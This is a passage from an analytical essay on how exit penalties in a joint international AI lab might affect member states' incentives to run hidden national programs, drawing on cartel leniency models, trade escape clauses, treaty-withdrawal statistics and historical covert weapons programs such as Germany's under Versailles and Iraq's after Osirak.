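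Worse results are possible if several parties share the secret. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *Crime and punishment*, modelled a cartel whose firms can confess in exchange for a lower fine. Generally higher fines make the cartel less valuable to each firm, so the firms spend more on avoiding detection to keep everyone silent. The lower risk of detection makes a larger overcharge profitable, so higher fines can lead to higher prices. In the model, this happens only when a leniency program exists, and it is less likely if firms keep their illegal profits after discovery, because they then have more reason to confess. Making the fine rise more steeply with the size of the overcharge reduces the overcharge, as intended.

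A covert AI program would most resemble a cartel if two members hid it together, with each able to expose the other. A program run by one government alone would not have that structure. For a pair, a punishment that grew with the size of the program would be safer than a uniformly harsh one.

### An exit price based on harm to others

The member in the model ignores how its departure affects the other members. *Making exit costly but efficient* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2019) proposes an exit price to correct this. In their model, a federation has two members whose benefits may turn out better or worse than expected. A member can stay, leave under an exit clause or leave by force. The ideal price equals the other member's loss from the exit, including that other member's administrative costs of separation.

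In the example, the dissatisfied state gains 8 from leaving, before any penalty is subtracted. If the others lose 5 when it leaves, a penalty of 5 still makes leaving worthwhile for it, and the group gains 3 in total. If they lose 11, a penalty of 11 makes leaving unattractive, which is the right result because the group as a whole would lose if it left.

Huysmans and Crombez, however, cap the exit charge at the point where a member would do better to leave by force, because nobody would use the exit clause if the charge were higher. They accept that some members will then leave even when the federation as a whole would be better off together, because a forceful departure would do even more damage.

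In a joint AI lab, the option of hiding would limit the exit penalty in much the same way. At q = 0.2, a member state will pay no more than 6.4 to leave openly. If the other members charge 11, the amount they stand to lose, it will run a hidden program instead of paying. If they charge 6.4, they won't be fully compensated, but they will know that the state has left and can stop sharing models with it.

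The exit penalty in the model is also a payment to the remaining member, as when the departing state takes on more of a shared debt. A chip embargo that hurt the departing state equally would compensate nobody, and exporters would lose sales. A payment is therefore the better way for founders to deter exit to a given degree.

The calculation requires a lot of information. Huysmans and Crombez assume that both members know all the payoffs, and they leave out secret cheating. They suggest a fixed price at the cap if the other member's losses can't be observed. In a joint lab, the cap would depend on a hidden program's value and its chance of discovery, the two things the remaining members would know least about.

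The evidence from Yugoslavia's breakup supports exit clauses more than exit payments. Montenegro left its union with Serbia peacefully in 2006, under a clause that allowed secession after three years. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Kosovo had no such clause when they left Yugoslavia or Serbia, and all four departures involved violence. But too much else differed between these cases to attribute the outcome to the clause. No federation has yet written an explicit exit payment into its constitution.

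Trade agreements, by comparison, often contain escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend an obligation if it compensates its partners. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that if the required compensation is too high, governments under severe domestic pressure will abandon the agreement, and if it is too low, they will use the clause constantly. A government that compensates its partners can return to full cooperation afterwards, which permanent withdrawal doesn't allow. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) reaches a related result in its model, where the best level of cooperation is never low enough to remove all risk of exit.

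### The argument that exit should be as costly as possible

The political scientist Jenna Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Governments in a federation are always tempted to contribute less than they promised, and each sees only an imperfect signal of what the others have done. They deter cheating by threatening to withhold their own contributions temporarily if the signal looks bad. Some cheating still remains. In a numerical example with three governments, each holds back a ninth of its contribution, and halving the severity of the punishment would double that share.

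A government that values the union in normal times may still prefer to leave once a punishment begins. To keep it in, the members have to threaten milder punishments, which reduces compliance. If exit is slightly more attractive still, no threat is both mild enough to keep everyone in and strong enough to sustain cooperation, so a union that would have benefited all its members breaks up. Bednar concludes that governments should make exit as unattractive as possible whenever a thriving union is worth more than leaving.

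This challenges the small model's assumption that S is fixed whatever the exit penalty. If a member caught cheating can instead leave, it avoids S and receives V − E. At q = 0.5, hiding then yields 18 − E/2, while leaving at the start yields 18 − E. The member hides at any exit penalty between 0 and 16, and complies above that. Raising the penalty from 5 to 20 would therefore move the member from hiding to complying, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

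The disagreement therefore depends on whether a cheater can escape punishment by leaving. Under treaty law, it remains responsible for earlier breaches, but that responsibility has little effect unless the other members can enforce it. If they can, a low exit penalty for honest leavers doesn't weaken the punishment for cheaters. If they can't, a low penalty helps both, and Bednar's case for a high one is strong. However, her model has no member that builds a rival capability in secret, so it can't show whether high exit penalties would lead to more secret programs where cheaters can still be punished after leaving.

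### Unknown and misjudged odds

No government would know its detection probability to the nearest tenth, but uncertainty alone changes little in the model. A member that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4 acts on the average, 0.25, and narrowly prefers to comply. Differences between members matter more. With an exit penalty of 5, a member with q = 0.2 leaves openly, while one with q = 0.1 hides. The second would leave openly only if the penalty were below 2.2. *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* shows that the heaviest sanctions may no longer be best when an authority can't tell in advance who is hard to catch. Founders of a joint lab would face this problem too, since the members best at secrecy would have no reason to reveal that skill.

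The member acts on its own estimate of q, the chance of being caught, which may be wrong. Kaplow and Shavell list underestimating the risk among the reasons people fail to report themselves. Leaders who believe that q is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 expect a payoff of 15.8 from hiding, though the true average is −1. Good inspectors deter hiding only if governments know how good they are, but intelligence services prefer to keep their methods secret.

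A member's choice also depends on how long the program would take. Stigler noted that the chance of at least one conviction rises with repeated offences, and the same is true of years of concealment. If the others have a 10% chance of finding a program each year, they have a 19% chance of finding it within two years and a 27% chance within three. In the example, a member would hide a program that produces its benefit in two years but not one that takes three. The model has to take as given how long a real AI program could stay hidden, which is a technical question.

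### Rivals, and programs that succeed

The model also leaves out what the member thinks its rivals are doing. Suppose q = 0.3 and exit is too costly to consider. If the member trusts the others, it complies, because complying pays 10 and hiding pays 7.4. If it comes to suspect that another member is already hiding a program, honest membership is worth less, say 4, because it may fall behind. A program of its own is worth more, say 18, because it would restore the balance. Hiding then pays more than complying. Two members in this position could both stay honest or both cheat, depending on what each believes about the other, so a false rumour might be enough to make both start covert programs.

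The most serious limit is that, in the model, a program that escapes detection until it pays off is never punished. That could happen with AI if the program gave the state so much economic or military power that other states no longer dared to act against it. At q = 0.2, the punishment needed to deter hiding rises by 4 for every unit added to H, from 28 when H is 12 to 380 when H is 100. At q = 0.1, it rises by 9 for every unit. Kaplow and Shavell cap the sanction at what an offender owns. States are comparably limited in what they can do to one another, so a large enough prize would make hiding worthwhile despite any threat they could carry out.

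Hiding would be easier to deter if success were less decisive. If the others could still impose the punishment of 20 half the time after a program succeeded, hiding at q = 0.2 would yield 3.6 instead of 11.6, and the member would comply.

A larger prize may also raise V, since a state that left could pursue it openly. The remaining members would then have more reason to demand a heavy exit penalty, just when hiding had also become more tempting.

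## Experiments and statistics on leaving, cheating and disclosing

Nobody can yet test the model's predictions on a strict joint AI lab, but economists have tested parts of them in laboratory experiments with students. The evidence on states comes from trade disputes, sanctions and the registers where governments record treaty withdrawals.

### Games with an exit option

Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players could also leave the group. Cooperators left no more often than defectors, and there was some evidence that defectors were more likely to leave. The researchers had expected cooperators to leave first, because a defector benefits from the others' contributions and earns more in the group than a cooperator does, so the same outside payment should tempt the cooperator sooner. Cooperators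 often stayed when they would have earned more by leaving, apparently out of the same concern for the group that had made them cooperate.

If states behave like this, letting members leave freely would remove some of those most likely to cheat, and blocking exit would keep them in. But the comparison is between cooperators and defectors, not between light and heavy exit penalties, so we can't tell from it what the departing defectors would have done if leaving had been harder.

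In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) varied the cost of leaving. They paired 316 people, almost all of them students in Jena, for a 32-round game. In each round, players chose between a joint project and a private one, learned which their partner had chosen, and then decided how much effort to spend, from 0 to 10. More effort made success more likely but never certain, and players never learned how much effort their partners had spent, so they couldn't tell whether a joint project had failed because of bad luck or a lazy partner.

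A player could gain by shirking. In the version where success was worth 20 points to each player, two partners who each spent 5 points on effort could expect about 8.5 points each. If one spent nothing while the other still spent 5, the shirker could expect about 9.5 points and the partner about 4.5.

The experimenters raised or lowered the barrier to exit by changing the payoff from the private project. Both partners were in the joint project in 98% of rounds behind the highest barrier, and in 87%, 63% and 30% as the barrier came down. The average payoff from a joint project stayed between 7.9 and 8.2 points in every version, including one in which nobody could leave. It would have been lower behind high barriers if players who were kept from leaving had shirked instead. Across joint and private projects together, players earned more behind high barriers (7.9 points) than behind the lowest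 (7.2), because fewer pairs broke up. Many of the break-ups were mistakes. At the moment of leaving, players underestimated the chance that their partner would stay by some 20 to 29 percentage points.

This experiment is the closest thing to a direct laboratory test of the hypothesis, and its result goes against it. But the rules forbade players to split their effort between the joint project and a private one, which is what a covert parallel program involves. Players who shirked saved some effort but built nothing, and there were no inspectors or punishments. The result is therefore good evidence that partners who can't leave need not slack off, but weak evidence about whether they would build a rival project if they could.

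Results from other games are less consistent. Gaudeul and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Claudia Keser and Claude Montmarquette, in which an outside option increased what people contributed to joint work. Wilson and Wu, in *At-Will Relationships*, varied the value of walking away from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that it hardly affected how often people cooperated but did affect how they punished each other. Players could punish by walking away or by staying and defecting, and they generally chose whichever was in their own interest. This is closer to the substitution the hypothesis predicts, since a player with a poor outside option has reason to stay and retaliate by defecting. Unlike a covert program, however, such retaliation is meant to be noticed by the partner.

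### Cartels that may confess

Antitrust authorities apply the theory of self-reporting to cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices, by letting the first member to confess escape the fine. It is hard to tell from court records whether this reduces cartels, because the records include only exposed cartels, while laboratory experimenters can observe every cartel that forms.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Each played one of two competing firms. Each firm earned 100 points a round at the competitive price and 180 at the best cartel price. A firm that undercut its partner when both were at the best cartel price could earn 296, leaving the partner with 20. Two players who agreed to discuss prices counted as a cartel until somebody exposed it.

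Cartels were legal under the first of four sets of rules. Under the others, the authority had a 10% chance each round of discovering a cartel and fining both members 200 points, and either member could report it. With fines alone, a member who reported it still paid the full fine. With leniency, a sole reporter paid nothing. With rewards, a sole reporter also collected the partner's fine.

| Rules | Players who sought a cartel when not in one | Rounds with a cartel | Cartels reported by a member, per round |
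|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 84% | 96% | not possible |
| Fines only | 57% | 58% | 9% |
| Leniency | 38% | 26% | 51% |
| Rewards | 48% | 23% | 94% |

Making disclosure cheaper therefore cut hidden cheating by more than half, even though the fine and the chance of discovery stayed the same. Pairs that broke up under leniency also seldom formed a new cartel at once, whereas close to 40% of pairs convicted under fines alone did. A partner's secret report seems to have destroyed trust in a way that discovery by the authority did not.

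Fines without leniency made cartels rarer but raised the prices of those that formed, enough to leave average prices higher than with no law. Players also used the fine to punish cheating. Of those whose partner undercut them, 29% reported the cartel to punish the partner, even though they lost 200 points themselves by doing so. Leniency brought average prices down again, but not clearly below the level with no law, because the cartels that survived it were unusually stable. Similarly, a policy that brought most secret AI programs into the open might leave a smaller number that were harder to break up.

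How much of this carries over depends on why confession was attractive. In a follow-up experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, found that where the first to report had immunity, a high fine deterred cartels strongly even if the authority had no chance of finding them itself. What players feared was each other. A government running a program alone has no partner who might confess first, so leniency would have to work on it through the discount alone. (Its own scientists could play the partner's part, if the lab offered them protection and a reward.)

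Field evidence on leniency is mixed. Bigoni and colleagues cite two studies that inferred the number of hidden cartels from changes in the number and duration of discovered ones. Nathan Miller found that the more generous rules the United States adopted in 1993 increased deterrence, while Steffen Brenner found no significant increase after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996.

### The escape clause in trade law

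Trade offers a larger test, among governments. From 1948 the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) bound its members to keep their tariffs at agreed levels. Article XIX let a government temporarily suspend such a commitment if unforeseen developments had led to imports that seriously injured its producers. The government was expected to compensate the exporting countries, typically by lowering tariffs on other goods. If it did not, they could withdraw concessions of equal value. Most governments also understood the article to require equal treatment of all exporters, so a government worried about cars from one country had to restrict cars from every country, and faced compensation claims from all of them.

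A government that used Article XIX didn't withdraw, but it faced a penalty for deviating lawfully and publicly. We can therefore ask whether governments that objected to the penalty deviated in other ways.

From the 1970s especially, many importing governments pressed exporting ones to limit their own sales, in arrangements known as voluntary export restraints. In 1981, Japan agreed to hold its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, and versions of that limit lasted until 1994. European governments had their own understandings about Japanese cars, and other restraints covered steel, machine tools and consumer electronics. GATT generally banned quotas on exports as well as imports, so these deals were at best legally doubtful, and trade lawyers called them grey-area measures. Governments made only modest use of the lawful route, Article XIX. Helfer's *Flexibility in International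 Agreements* gives a total of 150 invocations between 1950 and 1994, a little over three a year in an organisation that grew to more than 120 members.

Export restraints were also attractive because the exporter had little reason to complain or retaliate. When Japan shipped fewer cars, each car sold for more, and Japanese firms kept the difference. Consumers in the importing country in effect paid them, and other countries sometimes lost too. In 1988 the European Community won a complaint against Japan, when a GATT panel found that Japan had broken the ban on export restrictions while carrying out a semiconductor deal with the United States.

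So far this fits the hypothesis that heavy penalties for lawful exit encourage evasion. But Helfer, drawing on work by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, points out that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX declined steeply over the decades, until they played only a trivial role. Rosendorff and Milner's theory of escape clauses relies on compensation to keep users honest, but in practice users had mostly stopped providing it. If export restraints spread while the penalties for lawful exit were falling, those penalties can't fully explain the spread. The duty to treat all exporters alike may have mattered more, because an export restraint could single out one country.

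Selection could also explain the decline. Governments may have invoked Article XIX only when they expected nobody to demand compensation, and negotiated export restraints otherwise. In that case, compensation would look trivial in the record because it deterred governments from using the clause. A count of invocations can't separate these explanations.

### What changed after 1994

The Agreement on Safeguards, which came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, barred exporting countries from retaliating during the first three years of a safeguard if it followed the agreement's rules and responded to an absolute rise in imports. A safeguard could last four years, or eight with an extension. The same agreement forbade members to seek, take or maintain voluntary export restraints. They had four years to end existing ones, and each importing member could keep one until the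 end of 1999. Only the European Community used that exception, for Japanese cars.

The old export restraints then largely disappeared. Lawful safeguards were rare in the first few years and became more common around 2000. Both changes fit the hypothesis, but the reform reduced the penalty for lawful escape and banned the alternative at the same time. The ban might have ended export restraints even if governments had still owed compensation from the first day, and the restraints might also have faded without a ban once safeguards carried a smaller penalty. In a third change, losing governments could no longer block rulings against them, as they could under GATT, so a ban had more force than before.

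The lawful route may also not have become much easier. Governments no longer had to offer compensation at the start, but they had to justify their actions. Helfer describes this as a shift from compensation to "appeals to exception", in which a state must show that specific circumstances at home justify the deviation, and others can challenge it before the WTO's dispute settlement body. The United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002, lost the resulting case and lifted them the next year. WTO judges were generally strict with safeguards, and governments under pressure from import-competing industries mostly turned to anti-dumping duties on foreign goods sold below their normal price. These duties require no compensation and can target particular exporters. WTO members opened more than 300 anti-dumping investigations in 2001. Much of the demand for protection thus moved to another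 lawful and public channel, and a declared national program would have roughly the same role in a joint AI lab.

The ban has not held perfectly either. In 2018 the United States imposed new steel tariffs, citing national security rather than the safeguards rules. South Korea got an exemption by accepting a quota of about 70% of its recent average exports, and Brazil and Argentina also accepted quotas. In each case the country with the best standing to object had agreed to the deal.

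That consent is the main reason for caution in applying the trade record to AI. An export restraint evaded the common rules, but it was an open form of selective exit, since the exporting government knew about it and often the newspapers did too. A covert AI program has to stay hidden from every other member, which is harder and riskier. The trade record gives moderate support to a narrower claim, that governments look for ways around a lawful route they find burdensome, and that founders who ease the route should also close off the ways around it. It doesn't show how many of those governments would have cheated if they had needed to keep it secret.

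### Which governments use a lawful escape

Several human rights treaties also have escape clauses that let a government suspend certain rights during an emergency if it notifies the other parties, a step called derogation. Lawyers have long feared that repressive governments would use derogation as cover for abuses.

The statistical studies Helfer reviews found something different. In one, he and two colleagues examined derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007. The governments most likely to derogate were those of stable democracies, where courts were strong and voters could remove leaders. They usually disclosed which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak and leaders hard to remove, governments had little need to derogate, since they were unlikely to be held to account for violations. When these governments did derogate, they tended to give no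 details and to continue for years. A separate study by Eric Neumayer found that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies, but found no such increase in democracies.

A lawful exit from a joint AI lab might appeal to the same kind of government. A government that answers to courts, a parliament and a free press runs a risk at home if it is caught breaking a treaty, so it has more to gain from leaving lawfully than one that can silence its critics. Light exit penalties could then be most useful to the members that were least likely to hide a program anyway. The parallel is loose, since human rights violations mainly hurt a government's own people and other states seldom punish them, whereas secret AI work would threaten the other members directly.

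### Withdrawals on the record

*Exiting Treaties* draws on a database of multilateral treaties of all kinds, which Helfer compiled from the records of the United Nations and other organisations. It contains 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties (3.5%) had ever lost a member this way. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14% for those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War.

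Open withdrawal is therefore ordinary, but many of these withdrawals have little to do with dissatisfaction. Under some labour and shipping conventions, a state that ratifies a revised version automatically leaves the old one. The database rarely records a motive, and it leaves out threats to withdraw. It also excludes treaties that forbid withdrawal or lack an exit clause. That exclusion is sensible for most purposes, but it removes the agreements that are hardest to leave, where cheating should be most common if the hypothesis is right.

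Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* measured how much leaving a treaty harms a state's later cooperation with the remaining members. He collected ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and identified 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that stayed in force for the others. He then compared how often the remaining members and states outside the treaty went on to join treaties to which the leaver already belonged. He matched the two groups on trade, power, democracy and earlier cooperation with the leaver.

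Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties than the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of the expected 368. The effect was 5.3% one year after the exit and peaked at 9.8% after four years. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, although they could see the withdrawal just as well. This suggests that the damage came more from resentment among former partners than from a general reputation for unreliability. Withdrawals that attracted more attention did more harm, and those from economic or security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

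Schmidt's result means that the founders of a joint lab can't reduce the exit penalty to zero, even with a generous exit clause. The penalty for leaving a lab that members regard as vital to their safety could be much larger than the 7.9% average, because that average covers many obscure treaties and only nine of the 222 exits were from security agreements.

States that stop complying without giving notice don't appear as leavers in Schmidt's data. Nobody has calculated how many treaties a state loses when others discover that it has cheated, so these figures can't show whether states that leave openly lose fewer.

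### Sanctions that deter from the start

Research on nuclear sanctions provides the best evidence that heavy penalties can work. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions succeed by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programs. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions beforehand, he argued, so those with the most to lose never begin. The programs that do draw sanctions belong to states that were hard to hurt in the first place, which would explain why sanctions seldom stop a program already under way.

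Miller tested this on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to states acquiring sensitive nuclear technology, which made its threats more believable. From then on, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The states that still did so were mostly isolated ones. (The next section takes up individual programs.)

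If the same logic held for AI, a member that relied on its partners for chips might be deterred from building a rival program at all, openly or in secret. That challenges the hypothesis, but the sanctions Miller studied were a response to pursuing weapons, whether or not a state belonged to a treaty, and not to leaving one. They resemble the penalties in the model that fall on caught cheaters as well as on open leavers. His finding supports severe penalties for forbidden programs but gives no reason to punish a state that leaves and builds nothing dangerous.

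The finding has two weaknesses. Other things changed in the 1970s, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter controls on nuclear exports, and a statistical comparison can only partly separate their effects. The comparison also treats any state with no known program as deterred. That error is probably small for nuclear programs, since most of any size have eventually come to light, but it could be larger for AI if programs were easier to hide.

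### The missing count

No dataset allows a direct test of the hypothesis, because undiscovered programs are missing from the record. Suppose members of a heavily penalised agreement run ten covert programs and inspectors find 20% of them, while members of a lenient agreement run four and inspectors find half. Each agreement then has two known cases, and a researcher would conclude that the penalty made no difference. Better inspection under the heavy penalty would instead make the penalty seem to cause more covert programs than it does.

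Economists' indirect methods for studying cartels get around part of this problem, but they need a long series of discovered cases. There are enough cartel convictions for this, but too few secret weapons programs, and there has not yet been a covert program in a joint AI lab to discover.

Even a complete count couldn't show by itself that strict exit terms cause cheating, because governments don't set those terms at random. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit clauses of 2,536 investment treaties, which protect companies from one country when they invest in another. Some of these treaties let either side leave at any time, while others bind both for decades. Democracies whose firms invest abroad demanded longer commitments from autocratic partners than from democratic ones because they trusted the autocracies less. If autocracies then broke more promises, strict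 exit clauses would be correlated with cheating even if they didn't cause it. A joint AI lab would have the same problem, since its founders would want the strictest terms for the members they trusted least.

States also choose which treaties to join. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, although such agreements were few. Moderate limits on exit evidently don't necessarily deter members, and may reassure them that others won't leave suddenly. But a notice period only delays a state's departure, and the study doesn't show which states would refuse to sign if leaving meant losing access to chips.

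A laboratory experiment could avoid both problems, because the experimenter sets the exit terms and sees every act of cheating. To adapt the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, researchers would only need to let players secretly divert effort from the joint project to a private one, give partners some chance of noticing, and vary that chance along with the barrier to exit. The model predicts that higher barriers would increase secret diversion when the chance of discovery is low but not when it is high. Students playing for a few euros would be a poor stand-in for governments, but the result would at least show whether people substitute secret diversion for open exit.

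## Hidden programs where leaving was barred or costly

Past secret weapons programs offer a rough test of the hypothesis. Germany between the wars, Iraq, North Korea and Iran all hid military or nuclear work while bound by a treaty. Brazil's case is closer to what a member of a joint AI lab might do, because it ran a secret nuclear program alongside a joint one with West Germany. In each case, it matters what the country would have lost by leaving, whether its leaders considered leaving, what they hid and how others found out.

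### How often hiding has worked

In *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2022) classifies nuclear programs by how states pursue them. Sprinters build weapons openly and fast. Hedgers put the technical pieces in place but stop short of a weapon. Sheltered pursuers have a great power that tolerates their program, and hiders work in secret. MIT News reported that, by Narang's count, at least 29 states made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded. Of those ten, six were sprinters, three were sheltered pursuers and one, South Africa, was a hider.

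Narang names Libya, Iraq and Syria as hiders that others caught, and the book also treats Taiwan as a hider. Adding South Africa, which got the bomb, makes one success in five. The true rate may be lower, because excluding the nine successful sprinters and sheltered states from the 19 leaves ten states, with South Africa still the only success. Some of those ten may not have been hiders, so hiding seems to have worked between one time in ten and one time in five.

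Those are poor odds. With the model's numbers, a member facing a detection probability of 0.8 would hide only if the secret program were worth more than 130, thirteen times the value of honest membership. If the only penalty for being caught were losing membership, the program would need to be worth more than 50. Some programs failed for technical or political reasons, not because they were detected. Still, the states that hid must have wanted the bomb very badly, expected a light punishment or misjudged the risk. Narang thinks leaders often expect to lose the program but keep power. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for 17 years after Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007.

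Exit penalties play little part in Narang's explanation of why states hide nuclear weapons programs. A review from NDU Press (2024) describes his theory as a decision tree for a state that has already decided to build nuclear weapons. The branches are security threats, defence treaties, domestic agreement, vulnerability to intervention and protection by a superpower. A state hides its program if others could stop it and no great power will shield it. The model omits the cost of leaving a treaty, yet MIT News reports that it correctly predicts over 85% of the historical cases.

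This counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively. Narang built the theory and the classification together, so a good fit between them is less surprising. A state vulnerable to attack would also face heavy penalties for leaving a treaty, so the two explanations partly overlap.

Narang also sees an advantage in forcing states to hide their weapons programs. IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) quotes him as arguing that secrecy makes a program inefficient and gives others time to detect it. If so, heavy penalties could be worthwhile even if they led to more hidden programs, because more of those programs would fail. The argument applies to a joint AI lab only if secrecy would slow an AI program as much as it slows uranium enrichment.

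### A cheap exit clause with an unknown price

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All three could lawfully leave under Article X, which lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) explains that the state must give three months' notice and submit a statement about those events. It must notify the UN Security Council but doesn't need the council's approval.

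The treaty sets no penalty for using this clause or for cheating. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, found punishment provisions in 33% of a random sample of 234 international agreements, but in only 17% of the security agreements. The omission is notable in the NPT because its members have so much to gain by cheating. Koremenos argues that its drafters left punishment out deliberately, on the understanding that states could still punish a violator informally.

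The penalty for leaving the NPT therefore depends on politics, and a government has to guess what it would be. It might include the end of nuclear trade, economic sanctions or an air strike. A government that cheats has to make much the same guess about what will happen if others catch it. Governments have proposed ways to tighten the treaty's withdrawal clause.

### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

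The Treaty of Versailles gave Germany no right to withdraw. It limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and forbade tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Germany signed in June 1919 under an Allied threat to resume the war. The head of government, Philipp Scheidemann, resigned rather than accept the terms, and the new government gave in after the army's leadership advised that fighting on in the west was hopeless.

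German leaders had thus considered open refusal and knew the likely consequences. Allied troops already occupied the Rhineland, and in 1923, when Germany fell behind on reparations, France and Belgium marched into the Ruhr, the country's industrial heartland.

The German army kept its forbidden general staff under the name *Truppenamt*, or troop office. From 1925 it trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, beyond the reach of Allied inspectors, and later trained tank crews near Kazan. The navy secretly financed a firm in the Netherlands that designed submarines for foreign customers, which kept German engineers in practice.

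Much of this was discovered. Allied inspectors kept finding hidden weapons and prohibited organisations, so the Allies delayed leaving the Cologne area by about a year. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the army's dealings with the Soviet Union. Scheidemann, by then an opposition politician, denounced them in parliament, and the government fell. The inspectors still left Germany the next month, because the Allies had already agreed to withdraw them and wanted better relations. Meanwhile, by pretending to comply, Germany gained foreign loans, a seat in the League of Nations and an early end to the Rhineland occupation.

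After 1933 the secret work grew quickly. In February of that year Hitler told his generals that the build-up would be the most dangerous time, since France might attack before Germany was ready. In October Germany publicly walked out of the League of Nations and the Geneva disarmament conference, but it hid its air force for more than another year. The government was open about a withdrawal that carried little penalty while it concealed a build-up that might have provoked an invasion.

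In March 1935 Hitler announced the air force, conscription and an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy protested together, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let the German fleet grow to 35% of the size of the British fleet. Germany revealed its rearmament once it expected a weaker response and its army was becoming too big to hide.

Of the five cases, this one best supports the hypothesis. Germany had no lawful exit, open repudiation looked likely to bring very severe penalties, and Germany moved from secret to open rearmament as the expected penalties shrank. But in the Versailles case, the penalty for leaving cannot be separated from the penalty for rearming. France feared German divisions, and it would have minded much less if Germany had renounced the military clauses and then built nothing.

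The comparison is also limited because countries that lose a war and sign a treaty under threat have little loyalty to its rules, while the members of a joint AI lab would presumably have more, at least at the start. Hungary, on which the Allies imposed a similar treaty, also rearmed in secret. On New Year's Day 1928, Austrian customs officers found machine-gun parts, declared as ordinary machinery, on a train from Italy.

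### Iraq after the Osirak strike

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and placed its French-built research reactor, Osirak, under IAEA inspection. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981. The Security Council condemned the attack and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

Iraq had as good a case for using Article X that summer as any state has had. A country outside the treaty had bombed an inspected Iraqi reactor, and Iraq could easily have called the attack an extraordinary event. But it stayed in the treaty, and within months it released its leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret program to enrich uranium.

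That program grew over the decade from a few hundred people to several thousand. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned. The method was slow and used huge amounts of electricity, but the science was public and Iraq could make much of the equipment itself. German engineers later helped with a second method, gas centrifuges.

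IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities about twice a year and found nothing missing. Some of the hidden work took place at a research centre they inspected, in undeclared buildings that they did not routinely enter. Western intelligence services also missed the scale of the program.

Iraq's nuclear program was exposed only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council imposed far more intrusive inspections. A defector described the electromagnetic equipment, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The program had stayed hidden for almost ten years but had not yet produced enough material for a bomb. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the program might have stayed hidden for longer.

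It is much less clear what Saddam Hussein's circle said about leaving the treaty than what it built, so its reasons for staying have to be inferred from Iraq's position. Iraq was at war with Iran and depended on French weapons and money from the Gulf states. Leaving would have signaled to Israel that the reactor had been meant for bombs, and might have led to another Israeli airstrike. As a member in good standing, Iraq looked like the victim, and its buyers could approach European firms without raising as much suspicion.

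Membership also left Iraq with a stock of highly enriched reactor fuel, supplied by France and the Soviet Union and kept under inspection. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to turn that fuel into a single bomb, hoping to finish much of the work between inspectors' visits. Allied bombing ended the attempt. The IAEA's presence gave other governments confidence that the material was safe, and Iraq planned to exploit that confidence.

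Heavy penalties for leaving probably helped keep Iraq in the treaty, but lighter ones might not have changed its behaviour. Even if Iraq could have left without sanctions, it would still have faced an Israeli government prepared to bomb any reactor it considered dangerous. Iraq wanted secrecy as protection from attack. The treaty's exit terms couldn't provide that protection, because Israel, the most likely attacker, wasn't a party to the treaty.

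Founders of a joint AI lab might face the same difficulty. They could promise not to punish a member that left, but that promise wouldn't bind a hostile neighbour outside the lab.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. Members must conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA within 18 months, but North Korea took more than six years. During that time it ran its own reactor at Yongbyon and separated plutonium from the fuel.

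When inspectors finally arrived in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times, in different years. American satellite photographs showed two waste sites that might help resolve the discrepancy, and the IAEA demanded to see them.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It blamed American military exercises and accused the IAEA of bias. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the notice after talks with the United States.

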